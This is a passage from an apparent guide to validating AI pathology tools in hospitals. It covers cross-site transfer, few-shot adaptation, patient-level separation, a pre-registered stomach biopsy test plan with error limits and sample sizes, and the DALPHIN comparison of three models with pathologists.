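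On lung cancer slides from TCGA, five pathology encoders chose the correct match only 18% to 44% of the time, usually matching by hospital instead of tissue. Six general vision-language models scored 47% to 59%. On lymph node slides from two hospitals, the best general model scored 73% and the best pathology encoder 64%. On a breast cancer set from four institutions, the two groups scored about the same.

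This is good evidence against assuming that specialist models transfer to new hospitals better than general ones, but it doesn't show that general models transfer well, since 59% is only a little better than guessing. The comparison also somewhat favored the general models, because they were prompted to ignore staining, while the researchers compared the encoders' vectors without adjustment. A classifier trained on those vectors can learn to ignore the hospital signatures in them, which may be why Virchow and TITAN did well on slides from 74 institutions. The signatures are most harmful when software searches for similar images without such training, as some few-shot methods do.

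### Measure the fall on real cases

Evaluators can blur or recolor test images to imitate those from a new hospital. In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) compared this shortcut with real changes, using radiology questions. They adapted a medical model to CT and MRI scans, then tested it on X-rays and on artificially blurred, brightened or noisy versions of familiar images. The model's performance fell more on X-rays than on images with medium-strength artificial damage. CT scans and X-rays differ much more than images from two pathology laboratories do, so the effect may not be the same size in pathology. It still seems right to test on real cases from elsewhere and use altered images only as an extra.

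Kahl and colleagues also call for marking open answers by meaning and for baselines that don't use the image. They measure robustness by dividing accuracy on the new cases by accuracy on the familiar ones. ALPaCA's ratio is 82.0 ÷ 91.8 = 0.89 in Xi'an and 0.84 in Cambridge, and HiPath's is 0.95. SlideChat's ratio from TCGA to breast biopsies was 0.67. The ratio makes tools easier to compare, but it doesn't account for guessing. A yes/no tool that falls from 60% to 50% accuracy does no better than chance, yet its ratio is 0.83. Correcting both accuracies for chance before dividing gives the correct ratio, 0.

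### Adapting a tool with a few examples

If a tool does badly on local cases, the hospital may try few-shot adaptation, which means fitting the model to a task with a handful of labeled examples. There are three common ways to do it:

- Someone puts labeled images into the prompt, ahead of the new case. The model itself doesn't change.
- Software searches a library of labeled images for those most similar to the new case, and puts these into the prompt.
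- Brief fine-tuning changes the model slightly. A popular method, LoRA, trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones alone.

*In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues, 2024) made the first two popular in pathology, though it is now dated. The study gave GPT-4V small image patches from three public collections. Each two-way test had 60 patches.

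| Task | No examples | Ten random examples per class | Ten similar examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tumor or normal lining (CRC100K) | 61.7% | 90.0% | – |
| Two types of colon polyp (MHIST) | 56.7% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| Lymph node with or without breast cancer (PatchCamelyon) | 60.0% | 75.0% | 88.3% |

The examples helped, and similar examples helped more than random ones. The main claim was that GPT-4V could match or beat specialized models. It beat the best small classifier trained on the same few examples by 3.3 points on the polyps and 6.6 points on the lymph nodes, or two and four patches out of 60. A pathology encoder with the full training data still beat GPT-4V by 10 points on the polyps. In sorting colorectal tissue into eight types, GPT-4V with 40 examples trailed the pathology encoders by 18 to 19 points.

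Newer general models still have room to improve. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 58 breast images without giving them any examples. Their average accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 55.2% for calling every image benign. Stronger models have been released since.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models*, instead used the examples to improve the model's instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o described each labeled image and predicted the diagnosis. It then reviewed its mistakes and rewrote its instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that worked best. With as few as 30 images per class, the method reached over 90% accuracy at telling normal breast tissue from invasive cancer. It produces a page of written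 criteria that a pathologist can read and correct.

Fine-tuning gives the largest gains. In *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), it raised LLaVA's accuracy on PathVQA's closed questions from 54.7% to 91.4%. LLaVA-Med, the medical version of LLaVA, rose from 57.4% to 92.3%, so medical pretraining made almost no difference after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took little compute, but it used PathVQA's own training questions. Some of the gain probably came from learning how the dataset's grammar rules build false statements, which would not help in a hospital.

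Developers of whole-slide classifiers also report that adding language improves performance when there are few training examples. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 51 systems and rate that evidence as weak, because every comparison comes from the team that proposed the method.

The most relevant result for a hospital comes from Chai and colleagues, who used whole slides from real patients. With one training slide for each of the 14 tumors, a classifier built on TITAN was right more than 75% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. With eight slides per tumor, most of the encoders passed 80%. These results are limited because the classifiers chose from a fixed list of answers and didn't respond to typed questions. Chai and colleagues also drew most of the training cases from the same collections as their other experiments, one of which supplied the test slides. They don't state in their methods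 section that they excluded the test patients from training, so the published case list is worth checking for overlap.

Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a question-answering tool on one hospital's cases and measured how much of the lost accuracy this restored. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ALPaCA for breast cancer and reached 90.1% on detailed questions, but the slides were again from TCGA. Kahl and colleagues compared four fine-tuning methods on their radiology questions, and none was consistently the most robust.

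### Results depend on which examples the tool gets

A model given a few examples has to guess what they have in common. If the three cancer images happen to be darker than the three benign ones, "dark means cancer" fits them as well as any rule about the nuclei. Different examples would suggest a different rule. Six images are too few for such coincidences to cancel out, as they mostly do across thousands of training images.

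Erick, Müller and Kainz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Uncertainty Coresets for Robust Visual In-Context Learning in Histopathology*, measured this with ten runs per method. With three-shot prompts and random examples, LLaVA sorted colorectal tissue into eight types with 36.0% accuracy (± 6.7 points across runs). Retrieving similar examples raised this to 50.3% (± 5.5). On the polyp images, retrieval raised accuracy only from 59.8% to 61.1%, although it had added 10 points for GPT-4V. A gain with one model and task therefore does not reliably predict the gain with another.

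The most similar images may all show one pattern, which can make the model confident about the wrong answer, as in a case that Erick and colleagues show. Retrieval software may also pick images that match in color or scanner, as the MOSAIC results suggest. Erick and colleagues' method instead chooses one fixed set of examples that represents the whole collection. With the open model Qwen, it was about as accurate as retrieval (61.0% against 59.3%), and its results varied less between runs. A fixed set also has a practical advantage, because a pathologist can check every example once and the model uses the same ones for every patient.

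### Why success on patches doesn't carry over to diagnosis

Almost all the few-shot results above come from cropped patches, but a diagnosis concerns the whole slide. The difference is largest when the tool has to find something small. With ten similar examples, GPT-4V recognized 80% of normal lymph node patches. At that rate, checking every patch on a healthy slide with 14,000 patches would produce 2,800 false alarms. Even a tool that recognized 99.9% of normal patches would produce 14, and a rule that dismissed that few suspicious patches could easily miss a small metastasis.

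The tests also offer fewer choices than a pathologist faces in practice. Someone examining a polyp has to consider more than the two types in MHIST. The BACH collection has normal, benign, in situ and invasive images, but Hong and colleagues used only the normal and invasive ones, which are the easiest two to tell apart. They did test in situ against invasive cancer on another collection, which is closer to a question a pathologist might ask.

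A good result on image patches supports using the tool on regions a pathologist has selected, provided the pathologist has also narrowed the possibilities to the ones tested.

### Keep example patients out of the test

Patches from one patient look alike, so a tool that has seen some of them has an unfair advantage on the rest. Hong and colleagues took 200 example patches from a prostate collection with 155 patients, then drew 1,286 test patches at random from the remaining images. If every patient supplied the same number of patches and the examples and test patches were not separated by patient, about 73% of the test patches came from a patient who had also supplied an example. The advantage is probably limited here because the model kept only written criteria from the examples. It could be severe for a tool that retrieves labeled images, since the most similar image in its library will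 often be a neighboring patch from the same slide, with the correct label.

A hospital can prevent this with a few rules:

1. Assign whole patients to the example library or to the test before anyone cuts out patches. All of a patient's slides go together, including earlier biopsies, repeat scans and cases sent out for a second opinion.
2. Use a third group of patients to choose the prompt, the number of examples and the search software, then freeze them. Otherwise the test patients have influenced the tool even though none of them is in the library.
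3. Let the search software see only the example library, and record which examples it used for each answer. A pathologist can then spot duplicates and suspicious matches.
4. Repeat the test with several different sets of example patients, and report the worst result along with the average.
5. If the tool will also serve another hospital, run the test once with all examples from one site and all test patients from the other. A sharp fall means that the examples had taught the tool what local slides look like.

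## Design a local test before seeing the results

Suppose a hospital wants a tool to answer one question about stomach biopsies: "Does this tissue contain cancer?" The hospital biopsies 4,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have cancer. The endoscopist takes samples from five places in each stomach, the laboratory makes a slide from each sample, and the tool answers the question for every slide.

If the staff run the tool first and decide afterwards what counts as good enough, they can justify almost any result. For example, they might decide that blurred slides shouldn't count, or that "atypical glands" was close enough to "cancer". To prevent this, the hospital should write and sign a plan before anyone sees the tool's answers.

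### Fix the use, the model and the prompt

The intended use might read: "The pathologist sees the tool's answers on opening the case, then reads every slide and signs the report." The worst error in this use is saying that a slide has no cancer when it does, because a busy pathologist may then read that slide less carefully. A false alarm leads to a second look and perhaps an extra stain.

A model's name isn't enough to identify it. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, point out that models with similar names can differ in how users access them, which other software they can use and what safety layers the developer has added. The plan should therefore record the exact version, the access route, the settings and the full prompt, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that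 the vendor's software sends with each question). *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found the system prompt in only 27% of trial reports. If a vendor won't disclose it, the hospital can at least require notice before it changes.

If the model runs on someone else's server, 50 cases are worth repeating on the last day of the test. A few answers may differ anyway, as MedGemma's did between sessions, but a large difference suggests someone has changed the model.

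The tool writes text, so the plan also needs a rule for classifying each answer as "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". "Suspicious for carcinoma" could count as "yes", and "no definite malignancy, deeper cuts advised" as "cannot tell". Whoever applies the rule shouldn't know the diagnosis.

The test also needs a rule for combining the results from a patient's five slides. A false alarm on any slide counts as a false alarm for the patient. If the tool correctly answers "no" on 90% of benign slides and its mistakes are independent, it will clear all five slides of a cancer-free patient only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Mistakes on one patient's slides tend to coincide, so the real figure would lie between 59% and 90%. A vendor's per-slide figure therefore doesn't establish how many patients will get a false alarm.

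For patients with cancer, the test should count only the slides that contain cancer. Otherwise a false alarm on one slide could be scored as a correct detection even though the tool missed the tumor on another.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer for whom the tool answers "yes". Specificity is the share of patients without cancer for whom it answers "no". Pathologists who use the tool know its answer but not whether the patient has cancer, so they also need the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of "no" answers that are right.

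The positive predictive value falls when cancer is rare, as in the earlier PathVQA example. Here are the full counts for a tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on two groups of 2,000 patients:

| | Half have cancer | One in twenty has cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, answer "yes" | 950 | 95 |
| Cancer, answer "no" | 50 | 5 |
| No cancer, answer "yes" | 100 | 190 |
| No cancer, answer "no" | 900 | 1,710 |
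| Positive predictive value | 950 ÷ 1,050 = 90% | 95 ÷ 285 = 33% |
| Negative predictive value | 900 ÷ 950 = 95% | 1,710 ÷ 1,715 = 99.7% |

At this hospital, two out of three alarms would be false. Software that answered "no" to everyone would already be right for 95% of patients, so the 99.7% is less impressive than it looks. The hospital should therefore set limits on the two kinds of error, then work out what those limits mean for its own mix of patients.

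Sensitivity and specificity also have to come from the same cut-off. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) describes how the University of Texas Medical Branch tested Ibex's prostate tool, which detects cancer but doesn't answer typed questions, on 318 archived slides, 104 with cancer and 214 benign. The tool rated 91% of the cancers as high probability and the rest as medium. It also rated two benign slides as high. The department chair reported 100% sensitivity, which counts medium ratings as positive, and 99% specificity, which matches counting only high ratings as positive.

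The 100% sensitivity counts both high and medium ratings as positive, while the 99% specificity counts only high ones. If only "high" counts, sensitivity is 91%. If "medium" counts too, specificity depends on how many benign slides the tool rated medium, which the article doesn't give. The tool may well be excellent, but no single cutoff can achieve both published figures unless that number is zero.

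### Acceptance limits and the number of cancers

The hospital can derive its limits from what the errors would mean over a year. Suppose that it will tolerate a miss rate of up to 3%. Among 200 cancers a year, that is six patients whose pathologist would have to find the cancer despite a "no" from the tool. Suppose also that it will tolerate false alarms for 15% of patients without cancer. That is 570 a year, or 11 a week. These are judgments about harm and workload, and another hospital could reasonably choose differently. (A hospital may also want the tool to be non-inferior to its pathologists, which requires their results on the same cases.)

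A test can show only that a tool's miss rate is probably below some limit. If a tool misses a proportion p of cancers, its chance of missing none in a test with n cancers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives at least a 5% chance of missing none is about 3 ÷ n. The table gives exact values for this limit, including for tests with a few misses.

| Cancers tested | Missed | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
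|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 104 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 4 | Just over 3.0% |

So an AI that detects all 60 cancers in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in twenty. The College of American Pathologists' 60-case rule is for validating scanners, not for estimating miss rates. The second row is the Texas result, and even its 2.8% figure assumes that each of the 104 slides came from a different patient.

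With 300 cancers, the hospital can accept the tool if it misses at most three. This rule rejects most bad tools, since one with a true miss rate of 3% has only a 2% chance of passing. But it also rejects many good ones, since a tool with a true miss rate of 1% would pass only 65% of the time. Testing on 500 cancers and allowing up to eight misses would raise that 65% to about 93%, but collecting the cancers would take two and a half years of cases instead of 18 months. The hospital has to choose between these tests before seeing the results, because if the limit is three and the tool misses four, it will be tempted to relax the limit.

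False alarms are easier to measure because most patients don't have cancer. With 600 patients without cancer, the upper limit for the false-alarm rate would stay below 15% if there were no more than 75 false alarms. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) also advises choosing the sample size based on the precision required, and mentions presize, a free program that does the calculation.

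They also say that a test set may be used only once, on the finished product. If the tool fails and the vendor offers a better prompt, the new prompt must be tested on new cases. Ten independent attempts would raise the bad tool's chance of passing from 2% to 18%. Ten prompts tried on the same cases are not independent, so they would raise it by less, but the increase would still be due entirely to luck.

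### Consecutive cases, with some additions

Homeyer and colleagues recommend taking every case from a set period, such as a year, and keeping the artifacts and odd-looking tissue that occur in routine work. If someone picks the cases instead, the result depends on their taste. Suppose that a tool finds 99% of large cancers and 80% of tiny ones:

- If one cancer in ten is tiny, as in this imagined hospital's routine work, sensitivity is 97.1%.
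- In a set of clear teaching examples with no tiny cancers, it is 99%.
- In a set that a careful pathologist has made difficult, with half the cancers tiny, it is 89.5%.

The difficult set is best for finding weaknesses. The Texas staff deliberately included small cancers, unusual variants and benign tissue that mimics cancer, which makes their result more impressive. But only the consecutive set provides an estimate of how often the tool will be wrong in routine use.

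Testing every consecutive case takes a lot of work. Eighteen months of biopsies come from 6,000 patients, of whom 300 have cancer. The hospital can avoid most of this work by testing all 300 and a random 600 of the other 5,700. Sampling this way does not distort the miss and false-alarm rates, and the hospital can calculate predictive values from those rates and the true proportion of patients with cancer, one in twenty.

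A simple count can overstate the tool's sensitivity, because the hospital sorts patients by their original reports and some of the 5,700 may have a cancer that the pathologist overlooked. Each patient in the sample of 600 represents 9.5 of those patients. Suppose that the tool finds 297 of the 300 known cancers, and that reviewers discover two overlooked cancers among the 600, both of which the tool also missed. A simple count gives a sensitivity of 297 ÷ 302 = 98.3%. Counting each overlooked cancer as 9.5 gives 297 ÷ (300 + 19) = 93.1%. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two patients, but it is a good reason to review more of the 5,700 before accepting the tool.

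Poor scans belong in the main test if the laboratory would normally send them to the tool. If staff would normally rescan a slide, the test should use the rescan. Old slides may also need rescanning, because *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) recommends validating a tool on every scanner model it will be used with.

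For a tool that answers in fluent sentences whatever it receives, it seems better to put images outside the intended use in a separate set, although Homeyer and colleagues would leave them out. This hospital could collect 50 inputs that should be answered "cannot tell": badly blurred scans, slides with no stomach lining, tissue from another organ and a few questions with no image attached. Real rejects from the scanning room are better than artificially blurred slides, since Homeyer and colleagues warn that synthetic images can bias a test.

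The main test also needs a limit on how often the tool can decline to answer. Suppose the tool answers "yes" for 285 of the 300 cancers, "no" for three and "cannot tell" for 12. Its sensitivity is 95% if all the cancers count, and 99% if the 12 are excluded. Both figures are correct, so the plan has to specify which one to use. For this intended use, only the three wrong "no" answers could falsely reassure a pathologist, so only those count as misses. A cap on "cannot tell" answers, perhaps 5% of patients, stops a tool from passing by declining every difficult case.

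Rare diagnoses need a separate test set. Homeyer and colleagues note that a tool's accuracy can differ by more than 20% between groups of cases, and that the overall average does not show this. The hospital might see ten stomach lymphomas in 18 months, and even if the tool catches all ten, its true miss rate for lymphoma could be as high as 26%. Searching ten years of archives will turn up more cases, but these must stay out of the main result because they would make rare cancers look more common than they are. For diagnoses with only a handful of cases, the hospital should write "not tested".

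### Who decides what the right answer is

The reference standard can start from the signed report, as in PathQABench. Two other pathologists then read each slide without seeing the tool's answer or each other's. If both agree with the report, it is used as the reference. If not, a third pathologist joins them to settle the case.

Silberman and colleagues recommend at least three pathologists as a general standard, but accept one when a laboratory is checking a validated product for its own use. In Texas, one pathologist confirmed the original diagnoses. Using one pathologist takes much less time, but a single reviewer who knows the original diagnosis will probably agree with it too often. If reading a patient's five slides once takes five minutes, two readings for each of 900 patients take 150 hours.

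Reviewing only the cases where the tool disagrees with the pathologist's report saves time but biases the result. Reviewers will correct mistakes in reports that made the tool look wrong, but they won't catch a tiny cancer that both the pathologist and the tool missed. The review can therefore raise the tool's measured accuracy but can't lower it. A hospital that can't review every case should also check a random sample of the cases where the tool and the report agree, and extend the review if it finds errors there.

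Special stains settle some disagreements. In the stomach, single cancer cells can be hard to see among inflammatory cells, and an antibody against cytokeratin makes them stand out. But the stain goes on a new section from the block, which may not contain a tiny cluster that was on the original slide, so a negative stain doesn't prove that the original slide was benign.

Follow-up can also mislabel slides. If a patient turns out to have stomach cancer within a year, the reviewers should look at the old slides again rather than relabel them automatically, because the endoscopist may have sampled the wrong spot.

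Some cases will remain borderline. Suppose the panel can't agree on 12 patients, and the tool answers "no" for eight of them. With three misses among the 300 clear cancers, the miss rate is 1.0% if the borderline cases are excluded. If they all count as cancer, the rate is 11 ÷ 312 = 3.5%, and the tool fails. Excluding them makes the tool look better than it is, but counting every "no" as a miss is too harsh. A reasonable compromise is to base the decision on the clear cases, publish both rates and have a pathologist examine all eight "no" answers.

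The panel may also find slides that nobody could answer from, for example because the tissue is crushed. The correct answer for these is "cannot tell", and they move to the set of cases that the tool should decline. The panel has to identify them before seeing the tool's answers, or difficult cases will start to look unanswerable.

### Several slides from one patient

A vendor may report results on 300 questions that came from only 60 patients, five each. As with SlideBench's many questions per slide, the answers about one patient tend to be right or wrong together. The usual correction is to divide the number of questions by the design effect:

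1 + (questions per patient − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

The correlation is 0 if a patient's five answers are independent, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 questions give as much information as 300 ÷ 3 = 100 independent ones. If all 300 concerned cancers and the tool missed none, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 3% instead of 1%.

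An analyst usually has to estimate the correlation from the tool's own mistakes. If the tool made none, the test gives no evidence of how mistakes cluster, so the cautious choice is to count the 60 patients, which puts the limit back near 5%. The hospital avoids this problem in its main result by counting each patient once. For results per slide, the analyst can redraw patients at random thousands of times, keeping each patient's slides together, and see how much the result varies.

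### What the current guidelines cover

Two reporting guidelines fit this test. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist to suit AI. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adds details specific to language models, such as prompts. The STARD-AI numbers below follow *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

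| Decision in the plan | STARD-AI items | TRIPOD-LLM items |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and human check | 3, 15d | 3b, 19d |
| Model version, settings, prompt and dates | 13, 15a | 6a, 6c, 7c, 9a, 9b |
| How the hospital chose the cases | 7–11 | 5a, 16a, 16b |
| Rule for "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" | 15c | 6d, 6e |
| Reference standard, and who saw what | 12, 16a–17b | 8a–8c |
| Declined, borderline, missing or poor-quality cases | 19, 20 | 5e, 19e |
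| Sample size | 22 | 16d |
| Full table of answers, with intervals | 30, 31 | 17 |
| Stored answers for later audit | 40b | – |

Gallifant and colleagues treat multiple-choice questions as a classification task, so their item on the quality of free-text answers (7a) matters only if the hospital also evaluates the tool's explanations. Their items on summarization and model training don't apply. Mese and colleagues' 44-item REFINE checklist covers randomness and contamination more thoroughly and is useful for questioning a vendor's own study.

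The current general tool for judging bias in accuracy studies is *Quadas-3* (2026). QUADAS-AI, a planned tool for AI accuracy studies, is still in development, according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, a July 2026 review. Quadas-3 users first describe an ideal accuracy trial, then look for bias in four areas, which the University of Bristol lists as participants, index test (here, the AI tool), target condition and analysis. A hospital can do the same with its draft plan while there is still time to fix it.

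None of these guidelines sets a pass mark. A hospital could report every item perfectly and still accept a poor tool.

### The test plan on one page

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Pathologists see the answers on opening a stomach biopsy, then read every slide and sign the report |
| Tool | Exact version, access route, settings, question and system prompt, all frozen; 50 cases repeated on the last day |
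| Answers | "Yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for each slide, under a written rule, by someone who doesn't know the diagnosis |
| Main cases | From 18 consecutive months ending at least a year ago: all 300 patients with cancer and a random 600 of the 5,700 without |
| Separate cases | 50 inputs the tool should decline; rare cancers from the past ten years |
| Reference standard | Signed report plus two independent readings; a third pathologist and special stains for disagreements; one year of follow-up prompts a second look |
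| Miss | "No" on every slide that contains the patient's cancer |
| False alarm | "Yes" on any slide from a patient without cancer |
| Limits | At most 3 misses in 300, 75 false alarms in 600, and "cannot tell" for 5% of patients; at least 45 of the 50 unsuitable inputs declined |
| Borderline cases | Outside the main result; miss rate published with and without them |
| Overlooked cancers | If the panel finds any among the 600, it reviews more of the 5,700 before a decision |
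| Analysis | Each patient counts once; 95% upper limits for both error rates; separate results for small cancers, poor scans and each cancer type |
| If the tool fails | No second attempt on these cases; a new version or prompt gets new ones |
| Custody | The quality manager keeps the reference answers until the tool's answers are final |
| Signed and dated | Head of pathology, quality manager and statistician, before the first run |

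## Compare the tool with pathologists on the same cases

The plan for the stomach biopsies sets absolute limits, such as three misses in 300 cancers. A tool could meet these limits and still miss cancers that the hospital's own pathologists would have caught, or exceed them because of cases that most pathologists would also have got wrong. Pathologists therefore have to answer the same questions about the same images, so that the hospital can compare their errors with the tool's.

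The best evidence of this kind comes from DALPHIN, which Lems and colleagues released in May 2026. It compares GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PathChat+ with 31 pathologists from ten countries.

### Cases, questions and readers

The 300 cases come from six institutions, one each in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Spain, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Portugal. They cover 130 diagnoses in 14 subspecialties, including 41 that are not tumors. The pathologist who supplied a case marked up to four regions of interest for each question and wrote the reference answers, with access to the whole slides, the patient's history and any other tests. Models and readers saw only the regions and a low-resolution overview of each slide. The set contains 1,236 images, none larger than about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

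Each case has up to six questions:

1. Which organ or normal tissue is visible? (272 cases)
2. Is there a tumor? (300)
3. What is the lesion called? (300)
4. Is the tumor benign, malignant, in situ (cancer that has not yet invaded the surrounding tissue) or of uncertain behavior? (224)
5. A multiple-choice question written for the case, with three to six options. (300)
6. An open question written for the case. (285)

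Reading all 300 cases would have taken the pathologists too long, so the researchers used nested subsets:

| Subset | Cases | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 300 | The three models |
| Reader | 115 of the 300 | The models, one expert and three non-experts per case |
| Semi-expert | 60 of the 115 | All of these, plus two semi-experts per case |

An expert had more than ten years' experience in the subspecialty and a reputation among colleagues. Semi-experts practiced the subspecialty routinely but didn't yet meet that standard. Non-experts were residents, or recently qualified pathologists who didn't routinely practice it. A hospital should compare a tool with whoever does the job now, who may be a generalist in a small laboratory or a subspecialist in a referral center.

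### Results on the six tasks

These are the results on the reader subset. Organ answers that named a closely related tissue earned partial credit. Kappa measures agreement with the reference answers beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PathChat+ | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ | Score, 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
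| Tumor or not | Tumors recognized | 72.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| | Non-tumors recognized | 86.1% | 50.0% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Diagnosis | Text similarity, 0 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tumor behavior | Kappa | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Multiple choice | Accuracy | 78.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 84.3% |
| Open question | Text similarity, 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

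In the study's main result, PathChat+ showed no statistically significant difference from experts on four of the six tasks (tumor recognition, diagnosis, tumor behavior and multiple choice). The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro on two tasks and GPT-5 on one.

Pathologists use organ recognition to catch specimen mix-ups, and all three models were clearly worse at it than experts. In 36 cases from the full set, PathChat+ named no tissue and answered that no normal tissue was visible.

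PathChat+ did best on diagnosis, where it beat the non-experts on all eight text measures and came close to the experts. These measures reward similar wording, with the flaws described earlier, so a score of 0.86 doesn't mean that 86% of its diagnoses were right. The study doesn't report how many were correct. But PathChat+ beat both general models on every measure, so its lead over them is probably real.

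The experts did better than PathChat+ on harder cases and rare cancers, which the average does not show. On 72 cases that need only basic knowledge, PathChat+ scored 0.88 and the experts 0.84. On 20 cases that need in-depth knowledge, PathChat+ scored 0.82 and the experts 0.91, and on 33 rare cancers it scored 0.88 and they scored 0.96. These groups are small, and the researchers treat the comparisons as exploratory. But if the pattern holds, PathChat+ matches experts mainly on the cases where a pathologist is least likely to want help.

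The open-question scores are almost no help in judging who is better. Everyone scored between 0.61 and 0.64, and the experts hardly did better than the non-experts. If a measure can't distinguish a subspecialist from a resident, a similar score for Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't evidence that it is as good as either. Yet this is one of the two tasks on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from experts.

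The order of questions mattered as well. In the main comparison, each model answered a case's questions in sequence and could see its earlier answers. The researchers also asked each question on its own:

| Multiple choice, 300 cases | In sequence | On its own |
|---|---|---|
| PathChat+ | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5 | 74.3% | 80.7% |

PathChat+ went from first place to last. The general models probably improved partly because an early mistake can't carry over when questions are asked separately. When the questions came in sequence, both models misdiagnosed an actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin lesion, and then declined to answer the multiple-choice question about it because the question didn't fit their diagnosis. A hospital should therefore test a tool in the format its pathologists will use, whether single questions or a running conversation.

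### Similar accuracy, opposite mistakes

The three models differed a great deal on the behavior task, which included 158 malignant and 56 benign tumors (counts derived from the published percentages and scores). In sequence, their multiple-choice scores on the full set were within 3.4 points of each other, so someone choosing a tool by those scores would conclude that the choice hardly matters.

| Model | Malignant called benign | Malignant called in situ or uncertain | Benign called malignant | Benign called in situ or uncertain |
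|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53 (33.5%) | 10 | 6 (10.7%) | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 (8.9%) | 10 | 11 (19.6%) | 13 |
| PathChat+ | 17 (10.8%) | 0 | 9 (16.1%) | 0 |

GPT-5 called a third of the malignant tumors benign, about three times as many as PathChat+. It gave the answer "benign" 101 times, and in 53 of those cases the tumor was malignant. (The proportion would be lower in routine work, because DALPHIN has almost three malignant tumors for every benign one.)

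The models made the same kinds of mistake when deciding whether there was a tumor at all. GPT-5 missed 56 of 232 tumors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed three but reported a tumor in 34 of the 68 cases without one. PathChat+ missed five tumors and raised ten false alarms. If the models were used to check slides that a pathologist had read as benign, GPT-5 would often agree when the pathologist had missed a tumor. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch more of these tumors, but it would raise so many false alarms that pathologists might start to ignore it.

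PathChat+ never answered "in situ" or "uncertain", so it got all ten such tumors in the set wrong. Ten is too few to estimate an error rate, but a tool that only answers "benign" or "malignant" is a poor fit for borderline lesions. When pathologists were wrong about a tumor's behavior, they tended to choose "in situ" or "uncertain", while the models more often confused benign with malignant. Kappa doesn't reflect this difference because it counts all wrong classes equally.

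The mix of questions may partly explain why the multiple-choice scores were so close. Of the 300 questions, 106 concerned further tests or clinical knowledge such as treatment and prognosis, and another 75 mixed several subjects. Lems and colleagues told the question writers to leave out the lesion's name where possible, so that models would have to look at the images. But a model may still guess some answers from the options, and the study did not test the models without the images to measure how many.

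### "No significant difference" doesn't mean equal

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. In a small study, chance can produce large differences, so a tool can be much worse than experts without the difference being significant.

On the multiple-choice questions in the reader subset, the experts got 97 of 115 right and PathChat+ got 88. The gap is 7.8 percentage points. If two groups each have an accuracy near 80% on 115 separate cases, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends about 10 points either way:

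1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 115) = 0.103

The interval calculated from the actual scores for PathChat+ runs from 18 points worse than experts to 2 points better. The tool could therefore be as good as an expert, or it could get about 18 more questions wrong in every 100. With 30 cases instead of 115, the interval would extend about 20 points either way, and almost any reasonable tool could have been "not significantly different from experts".

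The number of tasks without a significant difference is therefore a bad way to rank tools. On tumor behavior, Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa was 0.62 and the experts' was 0.78, but with only 78 tumors this difference was also not significant. The researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. A correction could only have reduced the number of significant differences, so the models would have matched experts on at least as many tasks with exactly the same answers.

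### How to test whether a tool is good enough

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing any results, the hospital fixes a margin, which is the largest shortfall it would accept. The tool passes only if the whole 95% interval for its accuracy minus the pathologists' accuracy lies above that shortfall. A small or noisy study then leaves the tool unproved instead of making it look equal. (An equivalence test also requires that the tool is not better by more than the margin, which few hospitals would object to.)

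With a margin of 5 points, none of the DALPHIN models would pass on multiple choice. These intervals treat the models' and experts' answers as if they came from separate cases:

| Model | Right out of 115 | Difference from experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 | −6.1 points | −16.1 to +4.0 |
| PathChat+ | 88 | −7.8 points | −18.0 to +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | −13.9 points | −24.6 to −3.3 |

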